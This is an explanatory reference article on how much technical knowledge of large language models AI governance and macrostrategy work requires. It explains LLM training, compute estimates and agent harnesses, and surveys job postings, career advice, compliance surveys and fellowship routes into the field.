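# Whether AI governance and long-term futures research require technical understanding of large language models

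## What is the work, and what counts as understanding a language model?

AI governance is work on the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that steer how people build and use AI. Long-term futures research is the study of how advanced AI and other changes of that size could shape the far future. Its AI branch is often called macrostrategy. Much of the work in both fields now concerns large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network trained on text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs.

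People who come to AI governance or long-term futures research from law, economics or philosophy soon have to ask whether they must first learn how large language models work, and if so, how deeply. The advice they get conflicts, partly because advisers really disagree and partly because they have different jobs in mind or mean different things by "understand" and "must".

### Three typical tasks

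A legislative staffer might have to draft a rule requiring developers to test frontier models, the most capable models of the day, for dangerous capabilities before releasing them. The staffer must decide which models the rule covers. It could, for example, cover those above a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The staffer must also decide whether a firm that adapts someone else's model counts as a developer, and what a developer must do before it can claim to have tested a model. Much of the remaining work has little to do with models, such as choosing the agency that will enforce the rule and finding wording that will hold up in court. *AI policy in the US government*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes this kind of implementation as often a bigger bottleneck than coming up with good ideas.

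Part of the job is technical and is called technical governance. It includes designing evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do), measuring compute and protecting the model's files from theft. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* adds the task of explaining to a senator's staffer what a compute threshold means in practice.

A forecaster's work is quite different. A forecaster might predict the highest score on a certain benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with an agreed way of marking, at the end of next year. The forecaster collects past scores, fits a trend, considers what could change it, and gives a probability for each range of scores. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* counts this as a branch of policy research because it helps decision-makers anticipate developments before they have to react. The forecast depends heavily on details such as which version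 of the benchmark counts, whether the model may use tools, and how long it may work on each problem.

Macrostrategists work on questions that have no known answers to check against. Forethought, a small research group whose founders introduced it in *Forethought a new AI macrostrategy group*, studies how the world should handle a possibly rapid transition to superintelligent AI. *Forethought*, a call for applicants from MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, lists some of the group's topics, including the concentration of power, "multipolar" outcomes in which several actors hold power, and the circumstances in which people should hand power to superhuman AI. A researcher might start from a scenario in which one company automates its own research before any rival does, then ask who could command its systems, which institutions could still check that person, and whether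 a world with five such companies would be safer or worse. The argument draws partly on history and political theory, and partly on assumptions about how fast AI improves, how cheaply an owner can copy it, and whose orders it follows.

### How developers make a language model

An LLM works on tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. Developers fix the vocabulary of tokens before training starts. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues describe one standard method in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). An algorithm begins with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches a set size. "Highest" may end up as "high" plus "est".

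Given any run of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Multiplied together, these give the probability of a whole text:

P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

Here w₁ is the first token, w₂ the second and so on, and the vertical bar means "given". To produce text, the software picks the next token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

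Training at this stage needs no human labels, because the text already contains the right answer, which is the next token. The training program computes a loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1. Backpropagation then calculates how a small change in each of the model's weights (its adjustable numbers, also called parameters) would change the loss. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the program repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Programmers write this procedure, but they don't write down the grammar or chemistry that the weights come to encode.

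Most leading models arrange their weights in a design called the transformer. Its attention layers let each token draw information from the tokens before it, in proportions the model calculates anew for each text. Other layers then process each token separately. The design suits very large training runs largely because hardware can process all the tokens of a training text in parallel.

The first stage is pretraining, which is next-token prediction on trillions of tokens. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. For example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI pretrained V4-Pro, the larger of the two models described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on 33 trillion tokens. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, but only 49 billion are active for any one token.

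A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per active parameter per token. For V4-Pro, that is 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or roughly 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. A much smaller open model, with 2.8 billion active parameters and the 7.1 trillion pretraining tokens given in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), comes to about 1.2 × 10²³, roughly eighty times less. These crude estimates leave out every later stage of training. If the staffer had set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, V4-Pro might be above or below it, depending on whether the staffer's rule counted those stages.

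Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions or decline requests. Developers therefore fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model generates its own outputs and the training program makes rewarded outputs more likely. The reward can come from human preferences, or from an automatic check that a mathematical answer is right or that code works. DeepSeek-AI trained a separate specialist model in this way for each of several fields, including mathematics and coding, and then trained a single model to match the specialists, a technique called distillation. Post-training, the usual name for everything after pretraining, generally takes less computing than pretraining but a lot of human labour.

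### How a finished model runs

Inference means running a trained model, and extra compute can now go into it as well as into training. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, its "chain of thought", before it answers. Longer chains use more compute and often, though not always, give better answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training and inference compute, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pretraining. DeepSeek-AI found that its smaller model, V4-Flash, achieved results comparable to V4-Pro's on reasoning tasks when it had a larger thinking budget. One set of weights can therefore have several scores on the same benchmark, which matters to the forecaster. It also matters to the staffer, because a threshold on training compute doesn't count the compute used to run the model later.

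Most current products also connect the model to tools. van Duijn and colleagues describe the resulting agent as "agentic LLM = LLM + harness". The harness is ordinary code that assembles the prompt, sends it to the model and reads the output. If the output calls for a web search or for running a program, the harness does so, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating this until the task is finished. The model only produces tokens. This is why specialists distinguish a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access. A test of the model alone may miss what it can do with a good harness.

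### Four levels of understanding

Knowing roughly how developers make and run an LLM does not explain why a particular model gives a particular answer. Van Duijn and colleagues teach students to build these systems but still regard them as largely a black box, and interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside them. "Understanding language models" can therefore mean anything from knowing how developers make and run them to explaining the models that result. The scale used below to sort claims is this reference's own, not a standard in the field.

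| Level | Name | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conceptual understanding | Explain in words how developers train, test and deploy models |
| 2 | Research literacy | Read a machine-learning paper or evaluation report and judge what it shows |
| 3 | Hands-on skill | Train, fine-tune or evaluate models |
| 4 | Mechanistic understanding | Identify which internal computations produce a model's behaviour |

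Suppose four people, one at each level, comment on the release of DeepSeek-V4.

The person with conceptual understanding could point out that DeepSeek-AI has published the model's weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run it without the company's permission, and the company cannot recall it. Other people can also fine-tune the model, which can remove its safeguards. Understanding this requires no mathematics, and for many policy discussions it is the most important thing about the release.

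Research literacy (level 2) is useful when two estimates disagree. DeepSeek-AI estimates that its V4-Pro model is about three to six months behind the frontier. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the model in April 2026 and put the lag at about eight months. A reader at level 2 would first check what each party measured. DeepSeek-AI's figure comes from standard reasoning benchmarks, with the model at its maximum reasoning effort, while CAISI's comes from an aggregate over a suite of benchmarks. The two figures therefore measure slightly different things, and both organizations have some stake in the answer. The reader would also be careful with DeepSeek-AI's claim that V4-Pro needs only 27% of the computing per token that its predecessor, V3.2, needed. That figure applies to texts a million tokens long, so it is a poor guide to how much computing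 an ordinary chat needs.

Someone with hands-on skill doesn't have to take either figure on trust. They could download the weights, run their own test, and see whether the score changes when they alter the prompt or the thinking budget. They could also fine-tune the model and report how much effort it takes to weaken a safeguard. Van Duijn and colleagues set their students a textbook exercise in which they build a tiny chatbot from scratch, from tokenisation through pretraining and fine-tuning to deployment. A person who has done that has hands-on skill and is at level 3. They don't need to be able to build a frontier model, which takes a large organisation.

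Mechanistic understanding is still partial, because nobody has a full account of the internal computations of a model this size. A specialist might trace part of what happens when V4-Pro declines a request, for instance by altering its internal activity and checking whether the answer changes. Knowing the architecture is different from mechanistic understanding, though the two are easy to confuse. Someone could learn every equation in DeepSeek-AI's detailed description of its new attention design and still not know which computations lead the model to refuse.

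The levels are ordered by depth, but people do not always learn them in that order. An engineer who fine-tunes models every week may never have learned to read an evaluation report sceptically. A deeper level is also not necessarily more useful in a given job.

### What "needed" can mean

Even when the task and the level of understanding are specified, saying that knowledge is "needed" leaves several questions open, including who must have it. A think tank that publishes on model testing needs somebody who can judge an evaluation report, but that doesn't mean its constitutional lawyer must be able to. Jamie B, a former machine-learning engineer who moved towards governance, recommends having a few engineer friends who can roughly describe what work at an AI lab is like. Whether relying on other people's knowledge is good enough depends partly on what sociologists call interactional expertise,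 which is fluency in a specialism without the ability to practise it.

A person may need research literacy to do a job well in its second year without needing it when they interview. Employers' requirements for applicants therefore show what people need to get hired, and are only indirect evidence of what the work requires.

A skill can be an advantage without being a prerequisite. One person who does the work well without a skill shows that it is not strictly necessary, but not whether it helps. To find that out, one would have to compare similar people with and without the skill, and account for what the learners gave up, since six months spent on machine learning could have gone to administrative law or economics. In practice, people use the two terms loosely. 80,000 Hours calls a quantitative background "the main prerequisite" for technical governance, but also says that people with substantial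 skills in other relevant areas can fill some of these roles with much less technical depth, which makes the background closer to a strong advantage. In its call for macrostrategy applicants, MATS asks for clear writing and strong reasoning, and treats knowledge of a relevant field, such as philosophy or economics, as a bonus.

Finally, "technical" knowledge may not be about language models at all. Jamie B thinks it is useful to know how industrial AI companies train, test and deploy their products, how their engineers think and where those engineers get their news, none of which an online machine-learning course teaches. 80,000 Hours says deep expertise in hardware and information security is unusually valuable for governance. A specialist in chip supply chains could be indispensable to an export-control office while having only a vague idea of what attention does in a language model.

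These distinctions narrow some apparent disagreements. Jamie B answers "no, not really" when asked whether AI governance requires a technical background. But in his own example, watermarking (tagging a model's outputs to prove that AI produced them), he expects policymakers to read a few papers and know how reliable the methods are, which already takes modest research literacy. 80,000 Hours asks for people who can follow machine-learning research and, with exceptions, write code, but it has the more technical roles in mind. The two answers concern different jobs, and the levels of understanding they require are perhaps one step apart.

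## What do employers ask for, and how has that changed?

### From 2020 to 2024

Well before ChatGPT existed, people in AI policy were discussing how much machine learning they needed to know. In January 2020, Cullen O'Keefe answered questions online about his job on OpenAI's policy team, which he had joined the previous August, a few months after finishing law school. One reader asked how much knowledge of machine learning or computer science would be too much. O'Keefe replied that it was hard to imagine ever having too much (*I'm Cullen O'Keefe, a Policy Researcher at OpenAI, AMA*, 2020). He said that he and most of his colleagues kept studying, and that he expected never to have "enough" skill because the field moved faster than he could learn.

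O'Keefe thought the returns to studying machine learning were approximately linear, so that the hundredth hour is worth about as much as the first. But he said the same of several other skills, and elsewhere in the session he listed eleven law school subjects that had been useful to him, including administrative law and antitrust. His answer is a reason to keep learning machine learning, but it doesn't settle whether to prioritize it, because he didn't say which skill has the highest return per hour.

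In a similar session in July 2020, Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, seemed to take the opposite view. He did not think a strong technical background was at all necessary for useful work in AI governance. Many people then working on AI policy and ethics came from the social sciences or humanities, and he had helped write a long report on distributing the benefits of AI, though writing it took no substantial technical knowledge. But he also thought almost everyone in the field should understand the core concepts of machine learning, such as gradient descent, the difference between supervised learning (from labelled examples) and unsupervised learning (from unlabelled data), and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model go wrong. He thought people could learn these without a science degree, because the concepts matter more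 than the mathematics.

On the four-level scale, Garfinkel wanted everyone to have conceptual understanding (level 1) and thought only some kinds of research required more. O'Keefe addressed a different question, whether more knowledge keeps helping someone who already has the basics. They can both be right, since a lawyer can do useful work at level 1 and better work at level 2. Garfinkel's list of concepts is more dated than his general point. Someone who works on language models today probably benefits more from knowing how pretraining differs from post-training than how supervised learning differs from unsupervised learning.

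Requirements also varied by employer. O'Keefe, who had no part in hiring, passed on a note from his manager, Jack Clark, who called technical familiarity a prerequisite for policy work at OpenAI. Clark said this was because members of the policy team joined technical teams on projects such as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The team was as happy to hire someone with no degree and a verifiable record in industry as someone with a doctorate. It looked for an unusual specialism, such as the geopolitics of compute, and an interest in the technology. O'Keefe had studied philosophy, evolutionary biology and law, so people could evidently gain the familiarity Clark wanted without a computing degree.

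By 2023 employers were looking above all for people who could do "policy development", which means working out concrete proposals for what a government or company should do. That was the main finding of a small round of semi-structured interviews with people who hired for research organisations, think tanks and AI labs. Interviewees included staff of two research nonprofits, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and Rethink Priorities. Two further conversations covered technical work. All the organisations were interested in policy development because opportunities to get policies adopted were arising more often, and few people could both judge whether a policy was worth having and work out who would need to do what to implement it.

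The employers wanted different levels of technical knowledge for different work. Researchers didn't need a science or engineering background, but it helped to be comfortable with probability, statistics and other people's quantitative analyses. Think tanks close to government wanted people who could quickly learn about subjects such as chip manufacturing, and a scientific background helped with that. The technical researchers in shortest supply were those who could start with a vague question and work out exactly what to ask. One such question is how good decentralised training, which spreads a training run across many sites, is likely to get. Organisations can contract out well-defined engineering problems, but questions like this are hard to hand to an outsider. The weaknesses employers mentioned in junior researchers included poor writing, difficulty breaking a complex question into parts,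 and too little factual knowledge, including of how developers train leading AI systems.

The interviews covered so few employers that they are better evidence of how varied employers' needs are than of how many people they need. The employers were also describing people they hoped to find in future, and did not necessarily have open positions.

In March 2024, 80,000 Hours' *The case for taking your technical expertise to the field of AI* urged people with technical training to consider policy work. The nonprofit thought its long-standing enthusiasm for technical safety research might have led such readers to overlook it. Experts in Washington had told the nonprofit that policy employers were keen on credentials some people would consider modest, such as a bachelor's degree in computer science or a master's in machine learning. Governments were also adding staff. Britain had a new AI institute,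 the US was setting one up, and the EU was about to pass its AI Act and would need people to implement it.

The appeal shows that demand for technical people had grown, but not that everyone else had to meet a higher standard. An agency with thirty lawyers and no engineer may badly want an engineer without expecting the lawyers to retrain. 80,000 Hours itself listed law, international coordination, communications and operations management among the kinds of experience AI governance could use.

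### Current advice for three kinds of job

80,000 Hours now has separate reviews of technical governance, US government policy and policy research, and the technical requirement is different in each.

Demand for technical understanding is highest in technical governance. The quantitative background, paper-reading and programming that 80,000 Hours asks for in this field amount to level 2 and often level 3. Research posts call for many of the same skills as technical AI safety research. Yet several of the experts 80,000 Hours consulted stressed the value of being a "bridge" between technical and policy conversations, and some of the jobs involve more writing and talking about technical subjects than building. In policy organisations, political and bureaucratic skills count for as much as technical ones. People who advise government decision-makers on technical questions need less expertise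 than many imagine, according to 80,000 Hours, and a single widely read analysis of a specific problem, such as how to secure model weights, can make someone credible.

80,000 Hours says applicants for AI policy jobs in the US government need only enough "fluency" to engage seriously with the technology and the debates about it. They should know the basics of how AI systems work, the current proposals, and the technical and political disagreements. That is level 1, though a staffer who has to brief a senator on an evaluation report may need some of level 2. The organization puts as much weight on knowing which agency does what and on building relationships, because politicians don't have time to master every subject and rely on people they trust.

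Even so, technical experience helps people get these jobs. Law degrees and master's degrees in policy are useful in Washington, but 80,000 Hours thinks that a job in industry or technical research is often more valuable than a generic policy background, because it shows that the person understands the technology. A credential can therefore help someone get a job more than it helps them do it. For example, a congressional office that cannot test how well candidates understand AI may choose one with a computer science degree over a self-taught lawyer who would have drafted a better bill.

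In its review of policy and strategy research, 80,000 Hours calls prior research experience the most important qualification and names no single necessary background. Subject-matter expertise also helps, whether in the technical side of AI or in something like administrative law, economic policy or biosecurity. How much technical skill a researcher needs depends on the topic. Someone comparing ways to test models for dangerous capabilities needs at least level 2, but someone studying which agency could lawfully demand the test results can probably manage at level 1 if they can consult a technical colleague.

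These reviews suggest that the minimum has barely changed since Garfinkel's answer in 2020. He wanted people to know the core concepts, and 80,000 Hours wants them to know the basics and keep up with recent developments. The bigger change is that much more of the work now requires more than the minimum, as evaluations, compute rules and security standards have become separate jobs. This is a rough comparison between one researcher's opinion and a careers adviser's guides, and 80,000 Hours says it aims to draw technical people into governance.

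### What two research organisations ask of applicants

Job postings are more direct evidence because employers write them. The table lists two from 2025, Forethought's *(Senior) Research Fellow* in macrostrategy and GovAI's *Research Fellow* in AI governance, alongside Clark's description of OpenAI's policy team and the three career reviews. The levels in the last column are an interpretation.

| Role | Main requirements | Also helpful | Level |
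|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Research Fellow, Forethought (deadline November 2025) | Strong record of original research; own research directions; autonomy; clear communication | Experience of poorly understood, interdisciplinary questions | No level stated; probably 1 |
| Research Fellow, Forethought (deadline November 2025) | Record of committing to a project and doing it well; quantitative and conceptual reasoning; clear communication | Research or academic experience | No level stated; probably 1 |
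| Research Fellow, GovAI (deadline July 2025) | Excellent research; established expertise in a relevant domain; broad familiarity with AI governance | Deep expertise, for example in technical AI safety or US policy; advising policymakers; willingness to mentor | 1; higher for technical topics |
| Policy team, OpenAI (January 2020) | Technical familiarity; an unusual specialism | Industry experience or a doctorate | 1 to 2 |
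| Technical governance, per 80,000 Hours | Quantitative skills; following machine-learning papers; usually programming; explaining technical topics | Advanced technical degree; policy experience | 2, often 3 |
| US government AI policy, per 80,000 Hours | Basics of how AI works; knowledge of institutions; building relationships | Policy or law degree; technical or government job | 1 |
| Policy and strategy research, per 80,000 Hours | Research skills; clear writing; knowledge of recent AI developments | Policy experience; subject expertise | 1; 2 to 3 for technical topics |

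Neither Forethought nor GovAI requires applicants to know programming or machine learning. Forethought asks Research Fellows to be strong at quantitative and conceptual reasoning, which is its closest criterion to a technical one. That skill would help someone build a simple model of how fast AI research might accelerate, for example, but an economist or physicist could have it without having trained a neural network.

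Forethought seems to particularly value independence, judging by its salaries. Senior Research Fellows in the UK would normally earn £130,000 to £150,000, and Research Fellows £80,000 to £105,000. The two lists of criteria differ mainly in the record of original research and the ability to make progress without much guidance. Forethought also offered £10,000 to anyone who recommended a successful Senior Research Fellow it would not otherwise have found, and £5,000 for a Research Fellow. Since it offered fees of that size, it is presumably short of good candidates who can work on questions that hardly anyone has thought about in depth.

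GovAI requires expertise in some domain but lets the applicant choose it. Its interests range from compute governance and AI agents to industrial policy and AI in the Middle East. An applicant in compute governance would presumably need to show at least research literacy, while a specialist in international institutions would be judged on other expertise. Past fellows have come from computer science, political science, public policy, economics, philosophy and law, and others have worked in government, industry or civil society.

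Forethought's researchers are about as mixed in background. Its 2026 recruitment page, *Careers*, lists current staff's fields as computer science, history, economics, physics, philosophy and mathematics. Forethought also says it would be interested in hiring technical people who are thinking about what future model architectures might be like. That takes far more than level 1, but Forethought wants to add this expertise to the team and does not ask it of every applicant.

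Both employers publish their own research, so their postings are a poor guide to jobs at organisations that test models. One such organisation is METR, which 80,000 Hours calls a leader in auditing models for dangerous capabilities. The technical governance row in the table is a better guide to jobs at these organisations.

### Corporate compliance

Many people with "AI governance" in their job titles do none of this work. They work for banks, phone companies or recruitment firms, and make sure the company's own use of AI complies with the law and internal policy. The systems they deal with need not be language models. Randstad, a staffing company, for example, has to govern AI used for recruitment and selection, which the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk.

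The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. More than 670 people from 45 countries and territories answered its survey in spring 2024, and 77% of their organisations were working on AI governance. The privacy department and the legal and compliance department each had primary responsibility in 22% of cases, compared with 17% for IT, 10% for data governance, 6% for ethics and compliance, and 5% for security.

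These figures show which departments companies make responsible, but not what the people in them have studied, since a privacy office can employ engineers. The report's case studies give some idea of their backgrounds. IBM's core team combines project managers with specialists in software development, law and compliance. At Randstad, the legal and data protection department noticed the possible legal implications of machine learning in 2018 and then brought in IT. Kroll, a risk advisory firm, finds that many of its clients are beginning to see that they need data scientists and engineers as well as lawyers. Smaller companies tend to look for one person who can cover everything.

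Companies seem to find most of these staff internally. Only 10 of 671 respondents expected to need no additional AI governance staff over the following year, yet the IAPP found that just 8% of organisations were recruiting AI governance professionals. The IAPP suggests that companies may be drawing people from related departments, and reports that privacy professionals in particular keep being asked to take on AI. These employees have to decide how much technical knowledge to add to the jobs they already have.

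People who work in AI governance do seem to need some technical understanding. 49% of respondents named a lack of understanding of AI and its underlying technologies as an obstacle to AI governance, and 49% named a lack of understanding of compliance obligations. Fewer named a shortage of qualified AI professionals (31% in the report's chart of obstacles, but 23.5% in its summary). The IAPP also expects more demand for red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Red-teaming specialists need hands-on skill, but other people can contribute. For example, TELUS, a Canadian phone company, lets any employee join the team that tries to break its AI tools before release.

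The IAPP argues that privacy or ethics and compliance departments are better placed than IT to lead AI governance. In its survey, 67% of respondents were confident of complying with the EU AI Act where privacy led, 74% where ethics and compliance led, and 36% where IT led. These figures don't show that legal training matters more than technical training, because the survey measured confidence rather than actual compliance. The companies also differed in size and AI use. Those where ethics and compliance led had 43,460 employees on average, against 24,565 for the whole sample, and those where IT led were less likely to use AI at all. The IAPP also has an interest in the answer, since many of its members are privacy professionals.

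Pay is a rough guide to how much employers value technical skill. *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (Kanthasamy and Jones, 2025) draws on an IAPP survey of more than 1,600 people in March and April 2025. In the technology sector, the median salary was $221,000 in technical AI governance roles, about 8% more than the $205,000 in legal and compliance roles, so people there can evidently earn well without a technical role. Across all sectors, the median was $169,700 for people who worked on both privacy and AI governance, $151,800 for AI governance alone and $123,000 for privacy alone. These are raw medians, so differences in seniority or country could account for some or all of the gaps.

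### The shortage of managers and operations staff

AI safety organisations, including some that work on governance, have at least as much trouble finding managers as finding researchers. A review of senior management and operations careers by 80,000 Hours cites two talent surveys, its own and a grantmaker's, in which the hardest positions to fill were chief operating officers, chiefs of staff, directors of operations, and senior managers of programmes or people. One expert told 80,000 Hours that good programme managers were much harder to find than good researchers because fewer candidates are interested. The shortage gets worse as organisations grow. One nonprofit with about 40 staff, for example, plans to roughly double in size within a year.

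Part of this problem dates back to at least 2020, when O'Keefe remarked that far more people wanted to enter the field than were able to supervise newcomers. A post can also be hard to fill because it is unattractive, and the surveys cover technical safety groups as well as governance ones. Even so, six months spent on machine learning would not necessarily give someone a scarcer skill than six months spent running a team.

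Managers need some knowledge of AI, but less than researchers do. 80,000 Hours says that research managers typically need to know something about the research they oversee, and that the bar is usually lower for well-defined jobs such as building an HR or IT system. Experienced professionals are sometimes surprised to be rejected early for jobs that fit their background. Often they haven't shown "context", the field's term for an understanding of AI safety and the organisation's priorities. For example, a chief operating officer might have to budget on the assumption that AI will advance very fast. To do that well, they need to know why their colleagues expect this and what it would mean for the organisation. This requires level 1 knowledge and familiarity with the relevant arguments, little of which a course on training neural networks would teach.

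Some of the employers interviewed in 2023 complained that junior researchers spent too much effort on "context", by which they meant knowing which organisation was working on what. They gave this knowledge little weight in hiring because a newcomer can easily learn it.

### What a posting leaves out

A job posting describes the applicant an employer hopes for, but much of GovAI's selection comes after the written application. Candidates who get through that stage do a paid work test and may have to write a detailed research agenda for their first two years, followed by two interviews and reference checks. If the work test involved assessing a claim about a model's capabilities, research literacy would matter for getting the job even though it isn't in the posting. GovAI also encourages people to apply if they don't match every qualification, so the listed qualifications may be less strict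 than they look. According to 80,000 Hours, employers often find candidates for senior operations posts through trusted referrals and meetings at conferences, which give an advantage to people already known in the field.

An employer can also leave out a skill because it expects every serious applicant to have it. Someone who wants to spend years studying the transition to superintelligence has probably already read a lot about language models, so Forethought would gain little by asking for that knowledge. The people it hires may therefore understand machine learning even though it doesn't list this as a requirement.

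Staff backgrounds are better evidence of who was hired, but Forethought and GovAI list their staff's fields without saying how many people come from each, so a team with one computer scientist would look the same as a team with ten. The lists also don't show who was rejected, or whether a physicist was hired because of their physics background.

Even with complete hiring records, a researcher could not tell whether technical skill leads to better work. Suppose an employer scores applicants out of ten for technical skill and out of ten for policy judgement, which matter equally for the job, and hires people whose scores add up to about fourteen. One hire scores nine for technical skill and five for judgement, and another scores five and nine. They do about equally good work, so anyone comparing only the staff would conclude that technical skill makes no difference, even though each would do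 better with more of it. To make a fair comparison, a researcher would need to know how the rejected applicants did elsewhere, or follow employees who learned machine learning after joining.

The researcher would also need a way to recognise good work. Several experts have warned 80,000 Hours that a lot of AI governance research may be useless. When a government adopts a policy, it is usually hard to tell whether a particular piece of research made a difference, or even whether the policy was good.

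## How do people get into the work?

People who enter AI governance need to know something about both AI and the institutions that deal with it, and most arrive knowing more about one than the other. Among the main routes into the field, placement fellowships teach people who already know a technology how government works, while short courses and private study teach people about AI. Research fellowships give people time and supervision to produce work that an employer can judge.

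### Placement fellowships in Washington

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, pays specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies to work in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists the terms for 2027. Junior fellows typically have less than three years of full-time work experience and no PhD. They serve six months and can only work in think tanks. Fellows typically have a PhD or at least three years of relevant work experience, and senior fellows, a new level, have twelve years or more. Fellows and senior fellows serve twelve months and may get a second term. Base salaries start at $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and $190,000 for senior fellows.

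Horizon has no formal technical requirement, but competitive candidates have usually shown expertise in their technology. They can show it through coursework, a job, research, policy writing or "deep self-study". Past fellows include historians, lawyers and doctors as well as engineers and data scientists. Applicants don't need policy experience. Horizon selects fellows through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test.

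Horizon trains its fellows part-time and remotely from January to March. The training covers how the federal government works and skills such as memo writing, so Horizon expects fellows to understand AI already. Fellows then spend about two months approaching possible hosts, with Horizon's help, and the host they choose directs their work.

In a 2026 job advert, the Horizon Institute for Public Service counted more than 80 fellows placed since 2022 and another 35 in its 2026 cohort. It matches nearly all its fellows with a host, but that rate covers only people it has already selected, so it doesn't measure an applicant's chances. Over 90% of alumni have taken full-time jobs in policy or government. Many of them had presumably chosen that career before they applied, and some would have found such jobs without the fellowship. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable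 assessment written for donors, offers a little evidence that the programme itself matters. All the fellows interviewed for it felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service.

TechCongress, now in its eleventh year, places technologists in congressional offices for a year. It has placed 140 people, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026), and its founder, Travis Moore, says two-thirds of its graduates move into public service or nonprofits. Horizon's share is higher, but the two programmes count different kinds of job, and TechCongress fellows often have well-paid industry careers to return to.

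Older guides also list the Presidential Management Fellowship, a federal programme for people with advanced degrees. In February 2025, President Trump ordered the government to wind it down.

### What a technologist has to learn

Victoria Houed applied to TechCongress in 2019 hoping to work on consumer protection, and ended up in the office of the Speaker of the House. She worked on a bill to expand broadband and helped write an antitrust report on digital markets. She had known Congress only from the news, where the loudest members seemed the most important. She found that power depended more on leadership positions, committee seats and seniority than on good ideas. She then moved to the Commerce Department to work on AI policy and strategy, and in 2025 she helped start a nonprofit, the Recoding America Fund.

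Lars Erik Schonander already worked in policy when he joined TechCongress. He had been briefing congressional staff on technology for a think tank and felt odd recommending policies without having worked on Capitol Hill. He spent his year with the Senate Small Business Committee, helping to draft proposals to renew a multibillion-dollar programme that funds research by small firms. The new knowledge both of them gained was about Congress.

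Engineers can also move into governance without learning much politics. *Techies Wanted*, an essay encouraging people with technical backgrounds to consider AI policy, argues that most of the roles it describes require neither much political background nor unusually good social skills. This is plausible for people who design evaluations or work on ways to monitor chips, where a background in hardware or cryptography is useful. It is less convincing for congressional staff, given what Houed had to learn.

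According to the essay, even people in engineering jobs should know what their work is for. Suppose a government wants to restrict who can download a powerful model's weights. The restriction would make it harder for outside researchers to study the model, so an engineer might build a platform that lets them run experiments without holding the weights. An engineer who doesn't understand which policy's drawbacks the platform is meant to reduce could easily end up working on a related project that doesn't help.

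### Research fellowships

GovAI runs a shorter programme for researchers. According to GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, fellows work in person in Washington from 18 January to 9 April 2027 and receive a $21,000 stipend. It is open only to people who already have the right to work in the US. Think-tank researchers and government staff in the city may be able to take part without leaving their jobs.

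The Forethought stream at MATS suits people who want to work on macrostrategy. Each scholar meets a mentor once a week and is expected to set part of the project's direction. Besides the writing and reasoning skills mentioned earlier, the mentors look for good judgment about which research directions are likely to be productive. They don't list machine learning as a requirement.

The mentors came to the subject in different ways. Fin Moorhouse studied philosophy, then worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at Longview Philanthropy. Mia Taylor has a degree in mathematics and computer science and spent three years at the Center on Long-Term Risk. Tom Davidson studied physics and philosophy, and has been a data scientist at a startup, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and a research scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute. He also wrote reports on AI timelines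 and on whether AI could cause explosive economic growth. Two of the three have technical training, and all three had worked for at least one other research organisation or funder before joining Forethought. Three people are too few to show which part of their background mattered most.

### Courses, degrees and jobs

The quickest formal introduction is probably the Frontier AI Governance course from BlueDot Impact, which trains people for work on AI safety. It takes six days full-time, or longer alongside a job, and admission is selective. It covers the state of frontier AI, the main governance debates and how to enter the field. 80,000 Hours lists RAND, GovAI, CAISI and the policy teams of frontier AI companies among alumni's later employers. The list doesn't show how many alumni went to work at these places, or how many were already qualified when they took the course. Six days is enough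 time to gain conceptual understanding but hardly enough to develop research literacy.

Horizon also runs an online Career Accelerator from September to May for people who don't want, or aren't ready for, a full-time placement. According to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator* (2026), they include final-year undergraduates looking for a first job and mid-career professionals who need money and contacts to get through a transition of three to twelve months.

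A graduate degree takes much longer, and its value depends on the job. Senior US government posts often require or strongly favour a master's in policy, a law degree or a relevant PhD, and a graduate degree can let someone enter the bureaucracy at a higher level. Prestige seems to matter in the White House, where 41% of mid- and senior-level staff under President Biden had Ivy League degrees, according to 80,000 Hours' guide *The US AI policy landscape*. Congressional offices often ask only for a bachelor's degree and may promote staff faster.

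The guide generally advises newcomers to put contacts, credentials and general policy skills ahead of a job with "AI" in the title. A congressional intern may spend much of the day answering phones, but will learn how Congress works and meet people who can help later. The advice changes for anyone who expects the most important decisions about AI within three to five years. Someone who starts a three-year US law degree in autumn 2027 will graduate in 2030, when many of those decisions may already have been made. Someone with that view has good reason to take a junior job in Congress now and study AI in the evenings.

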